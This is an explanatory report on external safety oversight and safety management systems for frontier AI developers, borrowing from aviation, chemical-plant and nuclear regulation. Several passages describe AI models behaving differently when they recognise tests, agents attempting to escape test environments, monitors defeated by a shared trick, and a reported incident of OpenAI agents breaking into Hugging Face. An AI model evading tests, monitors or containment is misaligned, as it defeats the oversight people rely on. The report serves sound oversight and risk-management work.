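# External safety oversight and safety management systems for high-hazard AI development

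## What is external safety oversight, and why is it proposed for AI development?

External safety oversight means that people who do not work for a company check the safety of its dangerous activities. It is routine in industries where one failure can kill many people. Airlines, nuclear power stations and chemical plants run their own systems for finding and controlling hazards, and outsiders check that those systems exist and work. The outsiders' powers range from giving an opinion to shutting down a plant.

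*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how to argue that an AI system is safe, describes a growing body of work that would apply such methods to frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The premise is that some of what these companies do is high-hazard, meaning that a single failure can cause mass harm, even if failures are rare. The paper itself makes the narrower claim that frontier AI is safety-critical in some of the settings where people use it. Engineers call a system safety-critical if its failure could cause loss of life or significant property damage.

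### How a model is made, and when it can do harm

The core of a model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, which a computer adjusts repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides development into stages. Developers first collect and filter data, much of it from the internet. They then carry out the main training run, or pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model with chosen examples and rewards for good answers, alternating this with testing until the model meets their specification. They then connect it to other software, such as web access and filters for harmful content, and put it to use.

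During training, engineers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a working model that staff can load, test and use for tasks while training continues. Using a model inside the company that made it is called internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) identifies internal deployment as a key source of both benefits and risks, and reports that it had no visible governance at the time. The company may release the model to customers or the public later, or not at all.

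Developers can use a model internally for months before releasing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts this gap at about six months for OpenAI's GPT-4. Anthropic had an early version of its Claude Mythos Preview available internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. It then gave access only to a small set of cybersecurity partners, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. For GPT-5, the public record shows only that an outside tester had access for three weeks before launch, so the internal period may well have been longer.

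This makes release a poor time for the first safety check. The model that staff use is often more capable than anything the public has, and some staff work with variants that lack the usual safety filters. A model that writes the company's code may also be able to access the training infrastructure, security controls and model weights. Delaney and colleagues consider harm from a model that takes harmful actions on its own initiative and from an employee who misuses or steals it. Either could lead to sabotaged research, a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a copy of the weights outside the developer's control, even without a public release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. Delaney and colleagues deliberately exclude ordinary mistakes, such as faulty code from a model that took on too hard a task, but a full safety system would have to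 cover those as well.

Some hazards enter even earlier, through the choice of pre-training data, which is made before any check on the finished model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points to evidence that this choice greatly affects what a model can do and how it tends to behave.

The likelihood of the worst outcomes is much less clear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the evidence on risks from future capabilities consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. Outsiders also know little about how companies use their internal models, which makes the danger hard to confirm or dismiss.

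### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from older industries, and a chemical plant that stores a toxic liquid under pressure can illustrate all of it. Aviation has the clearest definitions, in the *Safety Management Manual* of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency.

A hazard is a condition or object with the potential to cause harm. A tank of toxic liquid is a hazard even if the plant maintains it well.

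Risk is the probability of a harm together with its severity. For example, a plant might estimate a one in 10,000 chance each year of a leak that kills people in the nearest village. The general management standard ISO 31000 defines risk more widely, as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain this difference and prefer the narrower safety definition for frontier AI. The choice matters because under the wider definition a delayed product launch is also a risk, and can be recorded in the same risk register as a leak.

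A safeguard is anything that stops a hazard from causing harm or limits the harm it causes; the aviation term is "defence". The tank's relief valve, which opens when the pressure gets too high, is a safeguard.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, a relief valve sticks, but an operator notices the gauge and closes the feed by hand, and nobody is hurt.

A safety management system (SMS) is the standing set of duties, procedures, records and reviews that an organisation uses to find hazards, control them and check that the controls work. Under a plant's SMS, for example, an operator who finds a stuck valve reports it, an engineer looks for the cause, and a manager with the necessary budget replaces every valve of that type. International aviation rules oblige states to require an SMS from airlines and certain other service providers. ICAO's *Adoption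 of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) extends this requirement to certified heliports and some operators of remotely piloted aircraft from 26 November 2026.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system or activity is safe enough in a stated setting. The plant's safety case might contain the argument that the tank can hold 40 tonnes at a given pressure, along with the valve tests and strength calculations that support it. British nuclear regulation formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, and engineers are supposed to keep the document up to date from the start of development until the system is scrapped. The SMS keeps the argument true during that time. If nobody tests the valves any more, last year's safety case no longer describes the plant accurately.

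*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) stresses that hazards can arise from interactions even when no single component has failed. At the plant, for example, pressure builds when a maintenance crew closes a pipe and the night shift then starts the pump, though both followed their instructions exactly. The paper applies methods designed for such cases to an AI coding agent working inside a frontier developer, and treats the staff, permissions and review process around the model as part of the system.

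### Four outside roles

Suppose the plant's owner wants to store the liquid at a higher pressure. Four outsiders might become involved, and people often confuse them with one another in public discussion of AI.

An adviser makes recommendations that the owner can accept or reject. For example, a consultant engineer might study the plan and recommend a second relief valve. In some industries, the law requires a company to appoint or consult a qualified person, called a statutory safety adviser, though this is a weaker duty than having to follow the adviser's recommendations.

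An assessor produces findings by testing. For example, a laboratory might put an existing valve on a bench, raise the pressure and find that the valve opens too late. That finding is true whether or not any rule mentions it.

An auditor checks whether a plant meets a standard. For example, if the standard requires a valve test every year, the auditor asks for the test records and may find that three of twenty are missing. A plant can pass this audit and still be dangerous if yearly testing is not frequent enough, because the auditor's job does not include judging whether the standard is adequate.

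A regulator can compel the owner to act. Its inspectors can enter the site, demand the laboratory's report and the auditor's list, and forbid operation at the higher pressure until the owner has fitted the second valve. The owner may appeal but may not simply refuse. ICAO reserves the term "safety oversight" for this function of the state, and uses "surveillance" for the inspections and audits that verify licence holders still meet the state's requirements.

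The four depend on one another. An inspector would have to guess without the laboratory's findings, and those findings could be ignored if there were no inspector to act on them. AI terminology blurs the differences between these roles. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "audit" for reviews of a model's performance and for reviews of a company's compliance with standards, whether insiders or outsiders conduct them. Saying that a model was "audited" may therefore mean that an outsider spent a month testing it with attacks, or that the company's own staff read through its paperwork. Physical closeness can also be mistaken for authority. An embedded assessor, a role that some AI companies adopted in 2026, works inside the company with access to internal systems and staff. This lets the assessor observe a training run more closely, but does not by itself give them the power to stop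 it.

### Why borrow from high-hazard industries?

The first reason for external oversight is that when catastrophes are rare, a company can learn very little about its own safety from a clean record. If a company had a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster each year (an invented figure), it would have about a 90% chance of going ten years without one, and its managers could sincerely conclude that their methods work. With five such companies, independent of one another, the chance of at least one disaster in the same ten years would be about 40%. High-hazard industries therefore try to learn from events short of disaster. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a key belief of safety engineering is that people can often anticipate and avoid catastrophic accidents if they pay enough attention to process and to the lessons of near misses. The paper lists independent verification among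 the practices that follow from this belief. Whether formal safety management reduces the number of accidents is a separate, empirical question.

The second reason is that developers know more about their models than outsiders do. They know what data went into a model, which safety problems came up during development and how the model did in internal tests, but they publish only part of this. They have legitimate reasons to withhold some of the rest, since publishing it could expose trade secrets or compromise security. But *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that the lack of visibility leaves policymakers and the public unable to measure or govern the risks of models in internal use. The owner of a chemical plant likewise knows more about its hazards than people living nearby, which is one reason inspectors have a right of entry.

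Developers also have a financial incentive to limit safety testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that many of the possible harms would fall on third parties, while the developer bears the cost of extra testing and may lose customers to a less careful rival during the delay. Several developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the report finds limited evidence on how well these work over time. An outside body that holds every competitor to the same requirement reduces the competitive disadvantage of being cautious, at least within its own jurisdiction.

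Other industries also differ from AI in who decides how much danger is acceptable. In *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, Özcan compared AI with nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals. In those four industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, developers must show that they meet it, and inspectors return to check. Ziosi and colleagues add that in aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Özcan found that AI relies mainly on self-governance and voluntary commitments. Statutes in California and New York have narrowed this difference by requiring developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, but Delaney and colleagues observe that the statutes set no minimum standard for the plan.

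### The main doubt

All of this assumes that the methods still work when nobody understands the machine very well. At the chemical plant, engineers can draw a fault tree, which traces an accident back to its possible causes, and estimate how often each cause occurs. If the pressure surges once in 100 years and the relief valve fails once in 1,000 surges, an uncontrolled surge should occur about once in 100,000 years, provided the two failures are independent. Nuclear regulators use calculations of this type. Nobody has equivalent numbers for AI. Ziosi and colleagues find that there is no stable scientific consensus, that risk models are immature, and that there is no relevant historical data for risks such as loss of control. Expert judgement can fill some of the gap, but its limits in this field have been little studied.

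Testing is also less reliable for AI models than for equipment such as a relief valve, which works the same way whether or not it is being tested. AI models increasingly identify some tasks as tests and behave differently on them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report concludes that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviours, although mature safety-critical industries often require such assurances.

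Car makers grade each electronic subsystem by how bad its failure would be, how likely that failure is to cause an accident, and how easily the driver could still avoid one. *Basic safety requirements for AI risk management*, an essay from the period of GPT-4, argues that this procedure fails for a language model because nobody can bound the severity of a failure when the model's full capabilities are unknown, and because the model has few separable parts to grade. Biologists study a virus of unknown lethality in the most secure class of laboratory, but that works because such laboratories exist and people know what they can safely contain. Some AI developers have since written their own tiered safeguards, but how much protection each tier gives is still largely unmeasured.

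The doubt is serious, and it is strongest as an objection to schemes that require a numerical measure of safety, such as a licence that depends on a proven accident rate. It is a much weaker objection to requiring developers to report near misses, review changes before making them, or name an executive responsible for safety. Those duties require honest records and someone with authority to act on them, and a developer can have both without a theory of how its models fail.

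### What researchers take from the nuclear comparison

Researchers have compared AI with the nuclear industry more often than with any other industry. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. Many are about bombs, arms races and treaties. A smaller, newer group is about domestic safety regulation and draws on the regulation of nuclear power stations, often alongside that of aviation, medicines or finance.

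The advice within that group is fairly consistent. Developers should act before harm occurs, using risk thresholds they set in advance. Some authors put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show that the risk is below the threshold. Several authors call for a single oversight body with a clear mandate and its own deep technical expertise, able to examine development and testing as well as deployment. One proposal has private auditors check governance and security under public supervision, while a public body runs the evaluations most critical to safety. Incident reporting is another recurring recommendation, and developers are advised to decide beforehand which events are reportable.

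Hatz lists the usual objections to comparing AI with nuclear technology. AI is intangible software and changes very fast, private companies lead it where states led early nuclear work, and no event has produced agreement about the danger as Hiroshima did. She replies that a comparison can be useful without close similarity, because it supplies concepts, shows what has failed elsewhere and widens the range of policies that people will discuss. This is a fair defence of the comparison as a source of ideas, but it gives less support to copying any particular rule. Hatz also included only works that make recommendations for AI, so she would have left out a paper concluding that the nuclear record offers no guidance. Agreement among the works she did include is therefore weak evidence that their advice would work.

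It is still unclear what good safety management of AI development would consist of, given how little anyone can yet measure, and who can make a company do it.

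## How does a safety management system work, and does it prevent accidents?

Until the 1970s, governments mostly managed industrial safety by writing detailed technical rules and sending inspectors to enforce them. *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* (Thomas, 2012), a report for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), traces how responsibility then shifted towards companies. In Britain, the Robens Committee recommended that a company's own managers take responsibility for its risks, and a 1974 law adopted the idea. Other governments moved in the same direction after disasters such as the 1976 dioxin release at Seveso in Italy and, a decade later, the Piper Alpha accident in the North Sea. When companies asked what they had to do, regulators assembled the safety management system from practices that looked sensible, rather than deriving it from research.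 ICAO's list has 12 elements, while Australian authorities listed 15 for aviation and 29 for rail.

### The four components in aviation

ICAO's *Annex 19 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2016) sorts the 12 elements of a safety management system into four components: policy and objectives, risk management, assurance, and promotion.

The policy and objectives part of a safety management system (SMS) establishes who is accountable for safety. An airline names an accountable executive, who signs its safety policy. The executive can delegate tasks but remains accountable for the whole system, which a safety manager runs day to day. The policy must commit the necessary resources, explain how staff should report problems, and state which conduct the airline will not tolerate and when it will not discipline people. The airline also specifies which levels of management may accept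 a risk. Its SMS manual records all of this, so an inspector can later check whether the person who made a decision had the authority to make it.

Risk management starts with identifying hazards. Suppose two crews report that they almost lined up with the wrong runway at the same airport. Safety staff look for the hazard behind the reports, such as two parallel runways with similar lighting, and search flight data for cases that nobody reported. They estimate how likely a wrong landing is and how bad it could be. A manager with the right authority then chooses a control, such as an extra cross-check between the pilots during the approach. Staff record the hazard, the estimate, the control and the manager's decision.

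Assurance is how the airline finds out whether the cross-check works. The airline picks a measure, perhaps misaligned approaches per 10,000 landings, sets a target and tracks the figure. If misaligned approaches do not become rarer, it has to find a better control. Internal auditors also sit in on flights to see whether crews do the check. Assurance includes management of change as well. Before the airline adds an aircraft type or closes a maintenance base, staff assess whether the change creates hazards or weakens an existing control. The airline keeps the tracked figures, audit reports and change assessments as records.

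Promotion means training and communication. The airline trains its pilots in the cross-check, records who has completed the training and explains why it introduced the procedure. All this depends on people reporting their own mistakes, so Annex 19 also requires governments to protect voluntary reports from use in disciplinary or court proceedings, with exceptions for cases such as gross negligence.

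The state responsible for an airline must find its SMS acceptable, and state inspectors have a legal right of access to the airline's aircraft, staff and records. In the amendment that applies from November 2026, ICAO also describes compliance with ordinary safety regulations as the foundation for an SMS. Those regulations include a large body of technical requirements for aircraft, crews and maintenance. Frontier AI developers have no comparable requirements, so their SMS would have to control more of the risk by itself.

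### The US rule for chemicals

The American counterpart for chemical plants is a 1992 rule from OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator. *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992) established the rule, which is known as 29 CFR 1910.119. The current text, in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, covers any process with at least a set quantity of a listed substance, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine or 100 pounds of phosgene. It is much more specific than Annex 19. The plant whose owner wants to store a toxic liquid at a higher pressure is again a useful example.

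The owner should already have a hazard analysis of the tank. To make one, the company first compiles written information on the chemical, the process and the equipment, including the safe limits for pressure and temperature. A team then works through what could go wrong. At least one member must have experience of that process, and one must know the method of analysis. In a hazard and operability study, one of the permitted methods, the team asks what would happen in each pipe or vessel with more pressure than intended, less flow, reversed flow and so on. The team must also consider human factors, the location of the facility, earlier incidents that could have been catastrophic, and what would happen if the safeguards failed. The company must document how it resolved each of the team's recommendations, update the analysis at least every five years and keep it for as long as the process exists.

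Raising the pressure triggers the management-of-change duty. Before making the change, the company must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, which operating procedures need revision, the time needed and who must authorise it. The only exemption is for a "replacement in kind", meaning a part that satisfies the design specification. An identical valve qualifies, but one with a lower pressure rating needs review even if it screws into the same pipe. Anyone whose job the change affects must receive training before the process restarts.

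If the modification is big enough to change the written safety information, as a new pressure limit would, the company then does a pre-startup review. The change review covered only the plan, so before any toxic liquid enters the tank, the company confirms that the installed equipment matches its design, that operating and emergency procedures are ready, and that every operator has finished training. For a new facility, it must also have completed a hazard analysis and dealt with the recommendations.

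The company must begin an investigation within 48 hours of any incident that could reasonably have led to a catastrophic release, including a near miss such as a stuck relief valve. The investigation team reports what happened, the contributing factors and its recommendations. The company then documents its corrective action, reviews the report with the affected workers and keeps the report for five years.

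The two schemes differ mainly in how much they leave to the company:

| | Aviation (Annex 19) | US chemicals (29 CFR 1910.119) |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the system | A named accountable executive | The employer, with no named executive |
| Finding hazards | A continuing process; the company chooses the method | A formal team analysis, updated at least every five years |
| Changes | A process to identify and manage new risks | Written procedures covering five listed points before any change |
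| Check before start-up | No separate element | Compulsory for new and significantly modified facilities |
| Incidents | One source for finding hazards; the state also investigates | The employer starts an investigation within 48 hours |
| Audit | Internal audit is one way to monitor compliance | The employer certifies an audit every three years |
| Regulator's approval | The state must find the SMS acceptable | The rule requires no prior approval |

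An inspector can check a chemical company's records against a date or a list, while Annex 19 makes it easier to hold a particular person to account. A regulator writing rules for AI could combine checkable records with personal accountability. OSHA also warns in its guidance on the rule that checklists suit a stable process but may miss the most recent changes in one that has changed a lot, which applies rather well to AI development.

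### How much risk may remain?

A company could always spend more on safety, and neither scheme sets a general point at which it may stop. British law sets one by requiring employers to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In a 1949 case about a coal miner's death, the Court of Appeal ruled that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The employer has to prove that it is.

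Suppose, using invented figures, that the tank has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a leak that would kill ten people, and that a second valve would prevent nine in ten of these leaks. Over 25 years the valve would save 0.0225 lives on average, which is worth £45,000 at £2 million per life saved. If the valve cost £30,000, the company would have to buy it. At £100,000, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the ALARP test would probably still require it, since a cost of about twice the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. The company could refuse to buy the valve if it cost £2 million.

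Britain's Health and Safety Executive applies the ALARP test between two limits. It treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances. Below about 1 in a million, it normally asks for no further measures. Between these limits, inspectors usually start by asking whether the company follows established good practice, and they expect detailed numbers mainly where the hazards are unusual or very large. The American chemical rule has no ALARP test, but it also relies on good practice, since it requires employers to document that their equipment meets accepted engineering standards. Frontier AI lacks both long-established good practice and accident frequencies, so a regulator applying ALARP to it would at first depend heavily on judgement.

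### Layers of protection

Where engineers do have numbers, they often multiply them through the layers of protection, meaning the successive safeguards that could each stop an accident. Suppose a pump fault sends too much pressure into the tank once in ten years. An automatic shutdown should stop the pump, but fails 1 time in 10. The relief valve should then open, but fails 1 time in 100. An accident happens only if there is a fault and both safeguards fail:

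1/10 per year × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/10,000 per year

This is one accident in 10,000 years on average.

The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. If half of the relief valve's failures come from a cause that also disables the shutdown, such as a maintenance crew that neglects both, that shared cause defeats both safeguards in 1 of every 200 faults. In another 1 of every 200, the valve fails from a separate cause, and the shutdown then fails about one time in ten. Both safeguards therefore fail in about 1 of every 180 faults rather than 1 in 1,000, so an accident happens about once in 1,800 years on average. That interval would be about 5,300 years if the shared cause accounted for only a tenth of the valve's failures, and 1,000 years if it accounted for all of them, in which case the shutdown would add no protection.

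All of these cases assume that the valve fails only 1 time in 100 when there is a fault. If that number comes from bench tests, it may leave out the shared cause. Suppose a hard frost causes one pump fault in ten, and the same frost freezes the valve shut and blocks the shutdown's sensor. Frost alone then causes an accident once in 100 years, a hundred times more often than the original estimate, even though both safeguards passed their indoor tests. AI developers face a similar problem if they use two monitors built on the same model, since the same trick might get past both.

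### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. One instrument showed the level falling while it was rising, and a high-level alarm did not sound. Liquid escaped through a vent stack and its vapour exploded. The blast killed 15 people and injured 180, according to *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*, a statement from the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

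At the CSB's urging, BP formed and funded an 11-member panel, led by former secretary of state James Baker, to examine its five US refineries. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) began from the premise that process safety accidents are preventable. Process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions, while personal safety concerns slips, falls and similar injuries. BP had greatly improved its personal safety record. According to Izundu's account of the panel's conclusions, BP's managers wrongly took the improving injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable too. Injury rates can improve while process safety stays poor, because measures such as handrails and hard hats prevent injuries but don't stop a tower from overfilling.

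Other evidence showed the real danger at the refineries. Consultants working for the panel reported that staff had ignored thinning walls in critical pipes and that equipment tests were overdue or badly done, according to ISHN's *Report details safety shortcomings at BP refineries*. They also concluded that BP had failed to learn from near misses at all five sites. BP already had a legal duty to test its equipment and investigate near misses under the American chemical rule, which had been in force for more than a decade.

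Safety engineers call an injury rate a lagging indicator because it counts harm that has already happened. A leading indicator measures the condition of safeguards before harm occurs. BP, for example, could have counted its overdue equipment tests in any month. Other leading indicators are the share of hazard-analysis recommendations past their deadline and the number of hours a plant runs with an alarm switched off. The CSB called on BP's senior executives to adopt new safety indicators and improve incident reporting. It also called on the company to add a director with expertise in process safety.

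Leading indicators can mislead as well. If a company rewards managers for finishing tests on time, they may rush the tests, which reduces the number overdue without making the valves any safer. Reported near misses may rise because the plant has become more dangerous or because workers have become more willing to report them. Somebody therefore has to check whether the indicators reflect the plant's actual condition, for example by retesting a few valves.

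### What the studies found

Thomas searched seven databases for peer-reviewed studies, published from 1980 to 2012, that measured how a safety management system or part of one affected safety. He screened 2,009 articles and kept 37. Of these, 23 dealt with ordinary workplace injuries and only 14 with rare, catastrophic accidents. Two of the 14 came from aviation and none from rail.

The evidence was weak by the standards of medical research, which Thomas used to grade it. Only one of the 37 studies was a randomised trial, and it did not measure whether safety outcomes improved. Another 17 compared organisations, and 16 reported outcomes without a proper comparison group. Eighteen studies relied entirely on people's own reports of safety. An optimistic manager who rates both the company's SMS and its safety will score both highly, so the ratings will be correlated even if the system does nothing.

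The results for workplace injuries are moderately encouraging. Most of the 15 studies with objective data found benefits, and two, in manufacturing and chemicals, found significantly lower accident rates at companies with a certified SMS. However, well-run companies may be more likely to seek certification, so the SMS may not be the cause. The studies also differed on which parts of an SMS matter. In construction, one team linked lower accident rates to incident investigation, audits, subcontractor management and safety incentives. In US manufacturing, another linked them to hazard identification, tracking of hazard controls and health promotion.

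Only four studies used objective data on high-hazard industries. In one, European sites' scores on a standard safety management audit predicted neither injuries nor leaks. A British study of offshore oil and gas linked fewer accidents to management commitment and health promotion. In the United States, Elliott and colleagues found no real relationship between everyday safety and catastrophic accidents. This matches what the Baker Panel found at BP, though the two findings are not fully independent, because Isadore Rosenthal sat on the panel and co-wrote the study. Thomas cautions that catastrophes may be too rare for such studies to detect an effect even if one exists.

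He nevertheless concludes that an SMS appears to reduce accidents in high-risk industries. This is a fair reading of the injury studies, but it goes further than four studies of high-hazard sites can support, and he concedes in his discussion that even the most recent research cannot adequately answer the question. His better argument is that some measures make sense without trial evidence. Nobody has run a randomised trial of parachutes, and a company that wants to stop an accident from recurring has to find out what caused it. This is a good argument for incident investigation but a weaker one for a system with 29 parts, because each addition takes time from the others and nobody knows which parts are essential. In *SMS Under the Microscope*, a Flight Safety Foundation article on the review, Darby (2013) asked whether the whole concept had been "oversold".

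Later work by Australian investigators has shifted from whether an SMS works to why it sometimes does not. The ATSB began its *Safety study into the limitations in the application of safety management systems* after several investigations found significant problems in how aviation organisations set up and used their SMS. The study is meant to document common deficiencies, so it will not measure how many accidents an SMS prevents.

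Canadian accident figures are only limited evidence that an SMS prevents accidents. Large Canadian airlines have needed an SMS since 2005, while the government delayed the requirement for smaller operators. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Watchlist 2012* (2012), the smaller operators had 91% of commercial aircraft accidents and 93% of the deaths from 2002 to 2011. But they also do different and often riskier flying, such as air taxi services and aerial work, and the period begins three years before the requirement for large airlines took effect.

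### When the system becomes paperwork

The same watchlist criticised the Canadian regulator for not always supervising companies effectively as they moved to an SMS. Under the older approach, an inspector could check whether equipment met a rule. To assess an SMS, the inspector must judge whether an organisation finds and fixes its own problems, which is much harder than confirming that it has an SMS manual. A witness told Canadian legislators, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that an SMS works only with a mature safety culture and that two companies can look the same on paper.

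People can also use culture to explain away any evidence against SMSs. Thomas cites a 2006 review in which accidents had fallen less than expected after SMS requirements were introduced. Most practitioners still believed in management systems and blamed companies for not adopting "effective" ones. They may have been right, but if every accident is taken to show only that the company's system was ineffective, no accident record could count against the approach.

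An inspector can avoid this circularity by testing the system before anything goes wrong. The American chemical rule requires records that make one such test simple. The inspector picks a recommendation from an old hazard analysis, finds the document that marks it as resolved, and checks in the plant whether the recommended change, such as a new valve, was made. The audit that the rule requires every three years could include the same test. But the rule requires only that at least one person who knows the process conduct the audit, and that person may be a company employee.

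## What would a safety management system contain at an AI company?

Staff at a chemical plant can easily identify a tank, its relief valve and the day its pressure limit was raised. An AI developer first has to decide what the equivalents are. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) worked through many of these decisions in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. They criticized the safety plans that AI companies had published by then for rarely drawing on the risk management literature, not looking for risks systematically, and not stating how much risk the company would accept. They argue that without a stated limit, risk can keep rising as models become more capable, while the safeguards become less adequate.

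Their framework has four parts: risk identification, analysis and evaluation, treatment, and governance.

### From hazards to a rule for stopping

Risk identification starts with the risks that researchers have already described. A developer may leave one out only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and must write down the reasons. People inside and outside the company then do open-ended red teaming, which means attacking the model without a fixed list of dangers in mind. This can uncover routes to harm that the analysts missed. For example, analysts might have assumed that a model's dangerous knowledge of biology comes only from its training data, when a model that can read very long documents could also pick it up from whatever a user gives it. Finally, staff write out each serious route to harm as a chain of steps, using fault trees from nuclear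 engineering and event trees, which trace the possible consequences of an initial failure.

Analysis and evaluation start with a risk tolerance, the level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed. Campos and colleagues prefer to express this as probability times severity over a period, as aviation does. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Where severity is hard to quantify, they would accept a probability for a described scenario, such as a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They think regulators should set the tolerance, but developers should state their own until regulators do.

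OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A risk tolerance also needs a probability, which this definition does not give. OpenAI has since proposed that developers use a common set of capability thresholds and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, the proposal leaves the exact threshold open.

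Developers can't directly measure the yearly probability of disaster, so Campos and colleagues translate the risk tolerance into two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks, is a proxy for the danger. A key control indicator, such as the share of escape attempts that the safeguards stop, is a proxy for the strength of those safeguards. The developer sets thresholds in pairs, so that if the risk indicator reaches one level, the control indicator must reach another.

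Here is one such pair, with invented numbers. A developer decides that there should be no more than a 1% chance per year of a model under test seriously damaging another organisation's computers. It plans 200 high-risk test runs a year. Experts judge that once a model can solve half of a chosen set of hacking tasks, its agents will try to leave the test environment in one run out of ten, and that one in 20 successful escapes would do serious damage. Without safeguards, the developer should expect:

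200 runs × 1/10 × 1/20 = 1 serious event per year

To bring this down to 0.01 per year, the pair must be "if the model solves half the tasks, the safeguards must stop at least 99% of attempts". Isolation that stops 90% of attempts would be enough if monitoring caught 90% of the remaining escapes in time, provided the two fail independently.

Suppose the next model tries to escape in half of its runs. The rate without safeguards rises to five events per year, and the safeguards now have to stop 99.8% of attempts. If the engineers cannot exceed 99%, the developer can cut the number of runs from 200 to 40, or wait. Campos and colleagues say development should pause until the safeguards reach their threshold. They add that few safeguards exist against the gravest risks, so in practice a developer often has to work with the existing safeguards and limit the model's capabilities instead.

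Showing that the safeguards reach the threshold takes a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that they miss no more than one attempt in 100, testers need about 300 attempts in a row without a miss. To be equally confident that they catch at least 99.8% of attempts, testers need about 1,500, and the test attempts also have to resemble what the model would try. The other inputs rest on even weaker evidence. Campos and colleagues suggest getting them from a Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and revise them after seeing the group's answers. The experts might be asked which hacking task a model would have to perform to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points. Their answer would be an opinion, but the developer could then test whether the model can perform that task.

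Treatment means choosing the safeguards, putting them in place and checking that they work. Governance means that each risk has a named owner, the board oversees how senior managers make decisions about risk, and auditors isolated from peer pressure can challenge those decisions.

Campos and colleagues argue that most of this work can be done before the final training run, which partly addresses the concern developers often have about delay. Staff can write the scenarios, set the risk tolerance and thresholds, and predict which safeguards the model will need. Only the measurements and open-ended red teaming have to wait for the finished model.

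### Which changes need a review?

The American chemical rule exempts a replacement in kind from review. For a model, the nearest equivalent would be restarting the same checkpoint with the same tools in the same environment. Most other events in AI development change something that matters for safety. Applying the chemical rule's logic to them gives a list roughly like this:

| Event | What may have changed | Review before going ahead |
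|---|---|---|
| New checkpoint | The model's abilities and habits | Automatic tests of the risk indicators, with a full review if a threshold is crossed |
| New tool or connected service | What the model can reach, including through the service | A map of every route the tool opens, and an attempt to exploit them |
| Internet access | Who can get hurt if something goes wrong | Approval by someone outside the team, with monitoring already running |
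| Wider internal deployment | The number of users, their permissions and the data in reach | A check of permissions and of safeguards against misuse by staff |
| Safeguard switched off for a test | The number of layers left | A substitute safeguard and an end date |
| Repair after a security problem | Whether the old tests still apply | A fresh test of the whole environment |

A training run can produce too many checkpoints for a committee to meet about each one. Automatic tests can handle the routine checkpoints, but only for dangers that the tests cover.

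Existing practice partly covers the review of changes. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI must revise its safety reports on a model if further training changes its capabilities or a new integration increases the risk, and must consider an update at least every six months for its most capable models. Revising a report is a weaker duty than reviewing a change before making it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a required safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, or from there to outside customers. Adding a new tool during the research stage would not trigger that review, so it needs a separate review requirement.

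The system must also specify who may stop a training run. An emergency shutdown at a chemical plant can itself be dangerous, and the plant may take days to restart. Pausing a training run wastes expensive computing time, but engineers can usually resume from the last checkpoint. That is a good reason to let many people stop a run, including the most junior engineer on call, and to let only a few people, all outside the team, restart it.

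### Three lines of defence

Banks and other large companies often divide risk management into three lines of defence. At an AI developer, the research and product teams would be the first line. They are responsible for the risks of their runs, so they look for hazards and operate the safeguards. The second line is a separate risk function, which sets the methods and thresholds and questions the teams' estimates. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the teams and the risk function do what they claim. It reports to the board so that the chief executive cannot withhold its findings.

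For example, a company may claim that a test environment is isolated from the internet. The research team tests the isolation before a run. The risk function decides how hard the test must be, and objects if the team used last year's model as the attacker. An internal auditor later picks ten runs and looks for their test results.

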